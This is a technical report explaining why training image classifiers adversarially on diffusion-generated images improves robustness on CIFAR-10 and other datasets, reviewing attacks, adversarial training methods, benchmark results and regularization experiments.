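# Why diffusion-generated images improve adversarial robustness without adding new information

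## Adversarial training and the puzzle of the generated images

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns a label to a picture. Someone with access to the network can make it mislabel a picture, often with high confidence, by altering the picture too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, and they call a classifier robust if such alterations don't change its labels. The defence that has held up best under testing is adversarial training, in which the network trains on altered pictures instead of clean ones. It works only partly, and it requires a great many images.

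In 2021 Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues showed in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* that many of the images used in adversarial training can be artificial. They added images from a generative model, a network that produces new pictures resembling the ones it was trained on, and the resulting classifiers were much more robust. But the generative model was trained only on the classifier's own training set, so it had no source of information that the classifier lacked, and it is not obvious where the improvement came from.

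### Adversarial examples

The best-known case comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They started with a photograph that GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They raised or lowered every pixel value by .007 on the network's internal scale, which is about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The altered picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

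The choice between up and down came from the network's own gradient. Training a network means pushing down its loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is, and the gradient gives the direction in which each pixel value would push the loss up. Goodfellow and colleagues moved every value by the same amount $\varepsilon$ in that direction:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

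where $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights and $\delta$ the change. Their account of why so little is enough is mostly arithmetic. Consider a unit that multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If every input moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that suits its weight, the sum grows by $\varepsilon m n$, with $m$ the average size of a weight. No single pixel changes much, but the total grows with the number of pixels, and pictures have a lot of pixels.

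Random changes of the same size as adversarial ones mostly cancel out, so training on noisy pictures is a poor substitute for training on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with random noise, and the networks still got 86% to 90% of adversarial examples wrong, about the same as a network with no protection (89.4%). Training on adversarial examples reduced this to 17.9%.

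The perturbation budget is the largest change an attacker may make to an image. Without a limit, an attacker could repaint the whole picture and fool anyone. Most of the work on generated images uses the $\ell_\infty$ norm, under which no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Most of it also uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, 5,000 per class, and a separate test set of 10,000. The usual budget for this dataset is $\varepsilon = 8/255$, which means that each red, green or blue value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8.

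### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside the average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximum represents the attack, which finds the change within the budget that increases the loss the most. Training then chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss small, which is the outer minimum. If the worst-case loss on an image is low enough, no permitted change can make the model misclassify it.

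Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack begins at a random point within the budget around the image. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves each pixel value a fixed distance in the direction of the gradient's sign. Wherever the total change now exceeds $\varepsilon$, it cuts the change back to $\varepsilon$ (that is the "projection"). Then it repeats. With step size $\eta$, one round is

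$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{proj}_{\varepsilon}\Big( \delta^{(k)} + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big( \nabla_\delta L(\theta, x+\delta^{(k)}, y) \big) \Big)$$

On CIFAR-10, the attack altered each image over seven rounds, with steps of 2 and a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. The network then takes an ordinary training step on the altered images. That step changes the network's weights, so the next batch needs new attacks. This typically makes adversarial training more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

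The evidence that PGD is a good enough stand-in for the true maximum is empirical. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers far above the rest. One-step attacks like the one on the panda were not good enough, because at larger budgets, networks trained against them overfitted to that attack and had no resistance to PGD. The PGD-trained network labelled 87.3% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. Ordinary training of the same kind of network gives about 95% on clean images, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy and still left the network wrong on more than half of the attacked images.

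Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, made the price adjustable. Their loss, TRADES, has one term for accuracy and one for stability:

$$L\big(f(x), y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x), f(x')\big)$$

The first term compares the network's output $f(x)$ on the clean image with the correct label. The second penalizes any difference between $f(x)$ and the network's output on the altered image, $x'$. On a small network, increasing the weight $1/\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5 raised accuracy under PGD from 26.5% to 50.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. The second term doesn't use a label, so TRADES is well suited to images that nobody has labelled. Many of the experiments with generated images use this loss.

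Those experiments also tend to use weight averaging. The training program keeps a second copy of the weights, $\theta'$, and updates it after each step by $\theta' \leftarrow \tau\theta' + (1-\tau)\theta$. With the common setting $\tau = 0.995$, the copy is roughly an average of the weights over the last few hundred steps. The experiments test the model with $\theta'$ instead of $\theta$.

Robustness is nearly as hard to measure as to produce, since an attack may fail only because it is weak. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), Croce and Hein traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the standard cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can round to exactly zero when a network is very confident. One CIFAR-10 defence looked strong for this reason, but dividing its outputs by a constant, which doesn't change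 its decisions, was enough to show that it was weak.

Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that doesn't change when the network's outputs are rescaled. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change to an image that changes the predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and queries the network up to 5,000 times per image. A test image counts as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and measured lower accuracy under attack than the papers had reported in all but two cases. For 13 models, the drop exceeded ten percentage points. AutoAttack has since become the basis of RobustBench, the main public leaderboard.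 In this report, robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack, and the attack is AutoAttack unless stated otherwise.

### Overfitting and the hunger for data

*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) showed on four datasets that adversarially trained image classifiers, unlike ordinary ones, get worse with very long training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end, even as the network kept getting better at resisting attacks on its training images. The paper called this robust overfitting. Keeping the checkpoint from the peak was the most effective remedy, and it alone brought plain PGD training level with TRADES. Weight penalties and the usual data augmentation methods did no better than stopping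 early; only extra unlabelled images sometimes did. A fair test of generated images therefore compares them with adversarial training without generated images, scored at its best checkpoint. Comparing them with the end-of-training network instead would inflate the apparent gain by about eight points.

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) suggests why the overfitting is so bad. It studies a toy problem in which each of two classes is a round Gaussian cloud in $d$ dimensions. With the right amount of overlap, a single labelled example is enough to classify new points with 99% accuracy. Classifying them robustly at a constant perturbation budget takes on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ examples, up to a logarithmic factor, and the lower bound holds for every learning algorithm. The need for extra examples depends on the data, since a simple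 thresholding step removes it in a second toy problem with binary pixels. But CIFAR-10 appears to be one of the hard cases. A network trained on it could fit the whole training set under attack and still classify only 47% of attacked test images correctly, and Schmidt and colleagues suggested that the dataset may be too small.

The obvious response to robust overfitting was to add more training images. When Rebuffi and colleagues added 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large web collection, robust overfitting disappeared. This makes sense because the new photographs contain new information about what frogs and trucks look like. Later experiments used generated images instead.

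### How a diffusion model makes images

Most of them came from diffusion models. The version that started this line of work is the DDPM of Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. To train it, one takes a real image $x_0$, picks a random noise level $t$ from 1 to 1,000, and blends the image with random Gaussian noise $z$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{c_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-c_t}\, z$$

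The coefficient $c_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ rises, so at level 1 the picture has a faint grain and at level 1,000 it is practically all noise. A network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and has to estimate the noise. The loss is the squared difference between the estimate and the noise that actually went in:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,z}\; \big\| z - \hat z_\phi(x_t, t) \big\|^2$$

That is the whole training task. Class labels play no part in it, and neither do adversarial attacks.

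Sampling runs the process backwards, starting from pure noise. In each round, the network estimates the noise in the image, and the program subtracts a small part of that estimate, adds a little fresh noise, and moves down one noise level. After 1,000 rounds, the result is a picture. Each new draw of starting noise gives a new picture, so there is no fixed limit on how many the program can generate. EDM, a diffusion model that Karras and colleagues published in 2022, needs only about 20 rounds and gives better images.

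"Better" here usually refers to the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). To compute it, one passes a set of real images and a set of generated ones through Inception, a standard image classifier, and records the activity of a late layer. Each set then reduces to the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of those features, and FID is the distance between the two summaries:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

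with $r$ for real and $g$ for generated. Lower is closer. On CIFAR-10 DDPM scores 3.17 and EDM 1.97. By convention the real images are the training images, and this matters for what follows: a generator that did nothing but hand back its training set would get an excellent FID. Measured against the test set instead, Ho and colleagues found 5.24 for DDPM.

### The recipe

*Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) sets out the method in the three-step form that later work follows.

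1. Train a generative model and an ordinary, non-robust classifier, both on the same 50,000 images.
2. Draw a large number of images from the generative model, and let the ordinary classifier label them. Such a label is a pseudo-label.
3. Train the robust classifier adversarially on a mixture of the real and the generated images.

Their labelling classifier was right on 95.68% of CIFAR-10 test images. They usually drew a million images, 100,000 per class, and in their largest runs 100 million. The objective in the third step is a weighted sum of two adversarial losses, one over the training set $T$ and one over the generated set $S$:

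$$\min_\theta \; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in T}\Big[\max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{x\in S}\Big[\max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, \hat y(x))\Big]$$

Here $\hat y(x)$ is the pseudo-label and $\alpha$ is the original share, the fraction of each training batch that comes from the real training set. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives plain adversarial training, while $\alpha = 0$ trains the robust classifier only on generated images.

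Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, replaced DDPM with a version of EDM that takes the desired class as an input, so each generated image already has a label. For their million-image sets, they still used an ordinary classifier to score five million candidates and kept the top fifth in each class. With an original share of 0.3, each pass over 50,000 images uses 15,000 real and 35,000 generated images, and takes no more computing time than a pass without generated data. Over 400 passes, however, training uses each real image about 120 times instead of 400, and each of the million generated images about 14 times.

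In Gowal and colleagues' best case, the recipe raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about nine points over the previous record for training without outside data. This went against the common view at the time, which they cite, that generative models lack diversity and that their samples cannot train a classifier as well as the original images.

### The puzzle

There is also a theorem that seems to stand in the way. Let "world" stand for the true distribution of images and labels, the thing the test set samples from. The training set $T$ is a sample from the world. A computer then produces the generated set $S$, pseudo-labels included, from $T$ and a stream of random numbers (initial weights, batch order, noise draws) that have nothing to do with frogs or trucks. Write $I(A;B)$ for mutual information, the amount by which knowing $B$ reduces one's uncertainty about $A$. The data-processing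 inequality, a basic result of information theory, gives

$$I(\text{world}; S) \le I(\text{world}; T)$$

The proof is short. The information that $T$ and $S$ jointly hold about the world splits up in two ways:

$$I(\text{world};T) + I(\text{world};S \mid T) \;=\; I(\text{world};S) + I(\text{world};T \mid S)$$

Given $T$, the only new information in $S$ is the outcome of random draws, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so the inequality follows.

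Since the second term in the same equation is zero, $T$ and $S$ together contain exactly as much information about the world as $T$ alone. The robust classifier in the recipe trains on both, so the hundred million generated images add no information, in this sense, to the original 50,000.

If none of the 5,000 frogs in CIFAR-10 faces the camera from below, a diffusion model might still generate such a frog, but the image would be extrapolated from the other images, which the classifier also had. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues applies here too, because it covers every procedure that turns a given number of examples into a classifier, including training a generator and then training the classifier on its samples. So if robust learning fails because there are too few real examples, generating more from the same data seems unlikely to help.

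The argument requires a generator trained only on $T$. This condition holds for the CIFAR-10 experiments with DDPM and EDM, but not for some of the others. For TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of the much larger ImageNet, Gowal and colleagues used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet itself, so a gain there could come from the additional photographs.

The gain on CIFAR-10 is real and doesn't contradict the theorem, which limits how much information the data contain but not how much of it a training run uses. The three proposed explanations are all ways that training could use more of it. The first is regularization, in which a million added images make it harder for the network to memorize the original 50,000 and so prevent robust overfitting. The second is denser coverage near class boundaries, where real images are scarce and a small change can flip a label, so additional images would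 define the boundary more precisely. The third is smoothing, in which the generator turns 50,000 isolated points into a continuous spread of plausible images that is closer to the true distribution than the points themselves are. All three could be true at once, but they imply different things about which generators should help. If regularization were the whole explanation, crude and blurry images should work about as well as good ones.

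## Benchmark results: how large the gains are

In 2020, the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained only on the official training set had a robust accuracy of 57.14% at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. It came from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* by Gowal and others. By 2025, the best figure without outside photographs was almost 75%, and every network that raised the record trained on generated images.

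In the two most recent steps, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) generated 300 million images with a newer model (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*), and Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) kept the older images but changed the classifier (*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*). Most classifiers in this field are WideResNets, convolutional networks whose names give their depth and width, so WRN-70-16 has 70 layers and is 16 times as wide as the basic design. ViT-L/2 is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches of 2 by 2 pixels and learns how the patches relate. In the table, one pass means training on 50,000 images, real or generated.

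| Year | Source | Network | Generated images | Passes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | *Uncovering the Limits* | WRN-70-16 | none | 200 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 1 million (DDPM) | 800 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 2021 | Gowal and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 100 million (DDPM) | 2,000 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 50 million (EDM) | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
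| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | WRN-94-16 | 300 million (newer model) | 10,000 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2025 | Wu and colleagues | ViT-L/2 | 50 million (EDM) | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Accuracy on clean (unaltered) images rose too. Adversarial training used to lower it by about ten points, but ViT-L/2 now scores slightly higher than the non-robust WRN-28-10 on RobustBench (94.78%).

Random variation between training runs explains very little of the gains. Gowal and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 ten times without generated images, and the robust accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.39 points. Wang and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.12 points in five runs with a million EDM images.

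The realistic ceiling is also lower than 100%. Three members of Bartoldson's team and GPT-4 tried to label the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the team's best network. By the team's criteria, 727 no longer showed a recognizable object of the right class, even though the attack had stayed within the budget. If people would label all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy would be about 90%. This rough estimate, based on very few raters, puts the 2024 network about halfway between the 2020 result and human performance.

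### The record in 2026

The record still depends on generated images. As of April 2026, each of the top ten entries on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard was either trained on at least 20 million generated images or built on a network that was. (ViT-L/2 is not on the leaderboard.) The best entry that used neither generated images nor outside photographs dates from 2024 and has 58.09% robust accuracy. Four years of work on losses, architectures and data filtering raised the best result in that category by about one point, though researchers probably put less effort into it once generated images were available.

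*DIGN* (2026) reports 76.11% for a small network, WRN-28-4, which is higher than any figure in the table. The method adapts classifiers that have already had robust training, using noise and a bilateral filter, a blur that preserves edges. AutoAttack alone can badly overestimate the benefit of such additions. An add-on called MeanSparse seemed to raise Bartoldson's network to 75.28%, but an attack that works around the add-on's unhelpful gradients reduced this to 73.10%, below the network's score without the add-on.

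Randomness at test time can make scores even more misleading. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, retested a randomized classifier with a published AutoAttack score of 46.0%. When their attack averaged over the random draws, the score fell to 17.3%. For this reason, RobustBench excludes defences that rely on randomness at test time. The 76.11% result is therefore hard to compare with the figures in the table. The highest result from adversarial training alone appears to be ViT-L/2's 74.97%.

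A stronger attack could still lower any of these numbers. Certified defences avoid this by proving, for each image, that no change within the budget alters the label, but accuracy suffers. One network from 2020 on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard is provably robust on 32.24% of test images and labels only 44.73% of clean ones correctly. Huang and colleagues note that certified defences are often slow at test time or do worse under actual attacks than adversarially trained networks, especially those trained on generated images.

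### Generated images against photographs

*Uncovering the Limits* also trained WRN-70-16 with extra photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, which raised robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87%. Gowal and colleagues later reached a similar 66.10% with DDPM images, but they used 100 million images and 2,000 passes. With a million images and 400 passes, they got 63.58%.

Rebuffi and colleagues offer a closer comparison, because they trained the same network, a WRN-70-16, with either extra photographs or generated images. RobustBench lists its robust accuracy as 66.56% with photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images and 64.20% with a million generated images. Clean accuracy was also higher with the photographs (92.23% against 88.54%), although there were only half as many of them. We would expect this if photographs contain new information and generated images don't. The generated images gave about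 three quarters of the photographs' robustness gain over the 57.14% baseline, though this comparison is a bit loose because the baseline comes from a different paper.

Better generated images nearly closed that gap. Wang and colleagues trained WRN-70-16 to 65.54% robust accuracy with a million EDM images and only 400 passes. Five million images and 800 passes gave 67.92%, which is higher than the result with photographs, and 50 million images gave 70.69%.

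These results don't show that a generated image is more useful for training than a photograph, because the best RobustBench entry with outside photographs dates from 2021 and is being compared with newer training runs. One reason nobody has improved on that entry may be that the owners of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew the collection because it contained offensive pictures. The clear advantage of generated images is supply, since Wang and colleagues could generate 50 million of them.

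### Other datasets and norms

The gains vary much more outside CIFAR-10. In the first six rows of the table below, Wang and colleagues trained the networks that use generated images. Gowal and colleagues trained the 2021 ImageNet pair, and Huang and colleagues trained the two pairs from 2026. The perturbation budget is 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm unless the table gives another.

| Dataset | Network | Generated images | Robust accuracy without | Robust accuracy with | Outside data |
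|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 57.14% | 70.69% | none |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 128/255 | WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 74.50% | 84.86% | none |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 30.03% | 42.67% | none |
| SVHN | WRN-28-10 | 50 million | 56.83% | 64.01% | none |
| TinyImageNet | WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 21.56% | 23.40% | none |
| TinyImageNet | WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 21.56% | 31.30% | in the generator |
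| ImageNet, 4/255 (2021) | ResNet-152 | 5 million | 44.44% | 45.30% | none |
| ImageNet, 4/255 (2026) | ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 49.40% | 54.34% | in the classifier |
| ImageNet, 4/255 (2026) | ViT-B/16 | 4 million | 51.62% | 54.88% | in the classifier |

The $\ell_2$ norm limits the overall size of the change, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, so an attacker can alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. The gain under $\ell_2$ is ten points, compared with nearly fourteen under $\ell_\infty$, but there were fewer errors to remove. Generated images removed about 41% of the errors under $\ell_2$ and 32% under $\ell_\infty$. Under $\ell_2$ too, they exceeded the best result with outside photographs, 82.32%.

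CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but only 500 per class, because it has 100 classes. A million DDPM images raised WRN-70-16's robust accuracy by 3.5 points on CIFAR-100, compared with 6.4 on CIFAR-10, while a million EDM images raised it by between eight and nine points on both datasets. Labels may account for part of the difference, since the DDPM images needed pseudo-labels, which are harder to get right with 100 classes, and the EDM images didn't. The final robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 42.67%, compared with the 36.88% that RobustBench lists for the same network trained with real extra images.

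The gains on SVHN, a set of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers, are steadier and smaller. A million DDPM images added four points, a million EDM images five, and 50 million EDM images seven.

On TinyImageNet, most of the gain came from outside data. Wang and colleagues trained EDM on TinyImageNet's training set, and adding a million of its images gained 1.84 points. When they instead used an EDM trained on the full ImageNet to generate images of the same 200 classes, they gained 9.74 points. The classifier, batch size and number of passes were the same. The share of original images fell from 0.4 to 0.2, but that is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference. About four fifths of the larger gain seems to come, through the generator, from photographs that the classifier's training set lacked. The 5.1 points that Gowal and colleagues gained with their ImageNet generator are therefore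 not evidence that generated images help without adding new information.

TinyImageNet has 500 training images per class, like CIFAR-100, but twice as many classes and four times as many pixels per image. The gain from the restricted generator may be small because a diffusion model can't learn enough from this data to produce useful images. If so, the method works only when the training set is large enough to train a good generator but too small to train a robust classifier.

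ImageNet has well over a million photographs, and in 2021 adding five million generated images improved robust accuracy by less than one point. In 2026, Huang and colleagues gained 4.9 points with ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, and 3.3 with a vision transformer, using only four million generated images. Their results weaken the case that a dataset this large has little to gain. Both classifiers started from DINOv3, a network that other researchers had pretrained on a different and much larger body of images, so their absolute scores are a poor test of what ImageNet alone can support. But each classifier had the same pretraining with and without the generated images, so pretraining can't by itself account for the gain.

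The generated images reduced robustness in one case. Huang and colleagues also attacked the ImageNet classifiers under the $\ell_2$ norm, which was not used in training. In this test, the generated images raised ConvNeXt-B's accuracy from 40.01% to 43.54% but lowered the transformer's from 53.26% to 50.75%, so more robustness to the attack used in training doesn't guarantee more robustness in general.

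### What changed along with the images

More and better images account for only part of the rise in the CIFAR-10 record. Wu and colleagues raised it from 70.69% to 74.97% using the same 50 million EDM images as Wang and colleagues. ViT-B/2, with a third of the parameters of WRN-70-16, scored 71.31% after 2,000 passes and 72.52% after three times as many. The larger ViT-L/2 scored 72.17% after 2,000 passes and about 75% after 10,000.

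The causes of the 2024 gain are harder to separate. Compared with Wang and colleagues, Bartoldson and colleagues used a deeper network, six times as many generated images from a better generator, and five times as many training passes. They also trained a much smaller network, WRN-82-8, on the same computing budget as the earlier record. It scored 71.59%, so part of the improvement came from dividing the budget better between network size and data.

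Larger networks score much higher, but generated images improve small and large networks by similar amounts. Without generated images, Gowal and colleagues report 50.64% for ResNet-18, 54.44% for WRN-28-10 and 57.14% for WRN-70-16. With 100 million DDPM images and long training, each improves by eight or nine points, and the small ResNet-18 scores higher than WRN-70-16 does without generated images.

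Training length is the hardest factor to isolate because its effect depends on the images. A run of 10,000 passes makes sense only with a large supply of images beyond the original 50,000, because of robust overfitting. Transformers seem to need the extra images even more. When Wu and colleagues trained ViT-B/2 for 1,000 passes on the real images alone, its accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack was 56.85%. With nine generated images for every real one, it was 73.77%. Robust overfitting probably inflates this 17-point gap, however, because they tested the last checkpoint instead of the best one.

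The two WRN-28-10 results in Gowal and colleagues' paper give a better estimate of what the images themselves contribute. A million DDPM images raised that network from 54.44% to 60.73%, a gain of 6.3 points, or about a third of the rise in the record since 2020.

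## Controlled training runs: data quantity, overfitting and regularization

That 6.3-point gain may come more from how the generated images change training than from what they show. If the images act only as a regularizer, they should help mainly by preventing robust overfitting, and other regularizers should work about as well. A regularizer is anything that keeps a network from fitting its training set too closely.

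### How many images it takes

Wang and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of EDM images but the same number of training steps. Each run lasted 400 passes, and 30% of the images drawn were original, so each run drew from the generated set 14 million times, whatever the set's size. The last column of the table is calculated from this total.

| Generated images | Pass with the best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, last checkpoint | Uses of each generated image |
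|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 91 | 54.37% | 45.29% | – |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.71% | 48.85% | 280 |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.85% | 53.42% | 140 |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.91% | 59.11% | 70 |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.76% | 62.77% | 28 |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.35% | 63.50% | 14 |
| 5 million | 395 | 64.05% | 64.05% | 3 |
| 50 million | 395 | 64.53% | 64.51% | at most about 1 |

(The last checkpoint sometimes beats the "best" one because Wang and colleagues chose the best with a PGD attack on 1,024 held-out images.)

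With a million generated images, robust accuracy at the end of training rises by 18.21 points. The early-stopped baseline splits this gain in two:

$$\underbrace{63.50 - 45.29}_{18.21} \;=\; \underbrace{(54.37 - 45.29)}_{9.08} \;+\; \underbrace{(63.50 - 54.37)}_{9.13}$$

Robust overfitting accounts for 9.08 points of the gain in robust accuracy, and early stopping recovers these without any new images. The other 9.13 points are an improvement over the best network trained on real images alone. So preventing overfitting explains about half of the gain, and a regularizer that only kept the network at its peak robust accuracy could not produce the rest. Preventing overfitting explains a smaller share of the gain in clean accuracy, which rises from 82.59% to 90.89% at the last checkpoint. Early stopping recovers only 1.96 of those 8.30 points.

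The second half probably doesn't come from using each real image less often, because the early-stopped network had used each one only 91 times, compared with about 120 in the runs with generated images. That network stopped early in a long run, when the learning rate was still high, which could have hurt its result. But a shorter schedule doesn't seem to help much, since Huang and colleagues list 55.27% for a slightly deeper network, WRN-34-10, after a 200-pass run.

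The middle rows of the table also fit poorly with the regularization view. With 200,000 images, robust overfitting lowers robust accuracy by less than one point, so there is little overfitting left to prevent. Yet increasing the number of images to 50 million improves the best checkpoint by another 4.6 points, out of a total improvement of 10.2.

### What the network memorizes

Adversarially trained networks can memorize a great deal. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, gave the CIFAR-10 training images random labels, so that there was no pattern to learn. A WRN-28-10 trained with TRADES still reached almost 100% accuracy on those images under attack. Data augmentation, weight decay and dropout did little to stop it. (Plain PGD training failed to converge on random labels, apparently because its gradients were too unstable.)

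They argue that robust overfitting comes from memorizing labels that are too confident. If a picture of a frog is close to a class boundary, it may no longer clearly show a frog after an attack, but the training label still gives "frog" a probability of 100%. In support of this, robust overfitting disappeared when the perturbation budget was small. Two networks trained from different random seeds also had trouble with the same images (a rank correlation of 0.85), which suggests that the difficulty comes from the images and not from the randomness of one training run.

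Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, turned a similar idea into a theorem. Suppose the attack changes the correct description of an image from "certainly a frog" to "90% frog". Leaving the label alone then has the same effect as mislabelling a tenth of such images. If the attack uses the true label probabilities, the fraction $p$ of wrong labels satisfies

$$p \;\ge\; \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L} \;-\; \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M \;-\; (\text{sampling error})$$

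Here $q$ is the average probability that a clean image's label is correct, $L$ limits how steeply the label probabilities change near an image, and $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ are the smallest and largest curvatures. For small budgets the first term dominates, so the bound grows with the budget and the ambiguity of the images.

One experiment tested whether distorted labels cause overfitting in adversarial training. A new network received ordinary training on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images that had been altered once, by attacks on a robust network. It overfitted badly when the attack budget was large, but it didn't overfit on images with random Gaussian noise, even when the noise was much larger than the attack. This suggests that the distorted labels caused the overfitting, rather than distortion in general. In very long adversarial training runs, a WRN-28-5's test error began to fall again after about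 1,000 passes through the data. Ordinary networks show the same rise and fall when many of their labels are wrong.

*How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) is a partial counterexample, reporting that adversarial training prevents a network from memorizing some wrong labels. An ordinary ResNet-50 labelled 99.98% of its clean training images correctly, but one trained adversarially with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.0 labelled only 86.03% correctly. This result is compatible with the earlier finding if memorization comes late and depends on the network and the budget. In Wang and colleagues' run without generated images, the training loss approached zero only in the last passes through the data, long after test accuracy had peaked.

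Generated images may also act as a regularizer because their labels are less noisy. Dong, Liu and Shang found less robust overfitting when they trained only on the real images that an ensemble of networks classified most confidently, and Wang and colleagues selected their million generated images in a similar way. But Wang and colleagues did no such selection for their larger sets, which gave slightly better results, so cleaner labels are unlikely to explain much of the gain.

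### What other regularizers achieve

If robust overfitting is the problem, methods designed to reduce it should show how much doing so improves robust accuracy. The table gives robust accuracy at the best checkpoint before and after adding each method. The last two rows show results for adding generated images.

| Source | Network | Added method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong, Xu and colleagues | ResNet-18 | label smoothing | 47.74% | 49.02% |
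| Dong, Xu and colleagues | ResNet-18 | distillation and weight averaging | 47.74% | 50.42% |
| Dong, Xu and colleagues | ResNet-18 | temporal ensembling | 47.74% | 50.59% |
| Dong, Liu and Shang | ResNet-18 | self-distillation | 47.35% | 49.05% |
| Huang and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | IKL | 55.27% | 57.15% |
| Huang and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | feature alignment | 55.27% | 57.71% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | CutMix | 54.44% | 57.50% |
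| Rebuffi and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 1 million DDPM images | 54.44% | 60.73% |
| Wang and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 1 million EDM images | 54.37% | 63.35% |

Label smoothing moves a little of the label's probability from the correct class to the others. Temporal ensembling penalizes the network for departing from a running average of its earlier predictions. Self-distillation uses a robust network's predictions as part of the labels for a second network of the same design. IKL modifies the loss that compares the network's outputs on clean and altered images. Feature alignment, which Huang and colleagues introduced, trains the classifier's internal features to resemble those of a diffusion model.

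Self-distillation is the clearest case of a method that nearly eliminates robust overfitting but improves the best checkpoint only slightly. Dong, Liu and Shang tuned the softness of the labels automatically, which reduced the drop from best to last checkpoint from 5.93 points to 0.25 and raised the best checkpoint by 1.7 points. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the drop from 5.04 points to 0.12 and raised the best checkpoint by 1.6. Temporal ensembling produced a larger gain of 2.85 points but left a drop of about one point.

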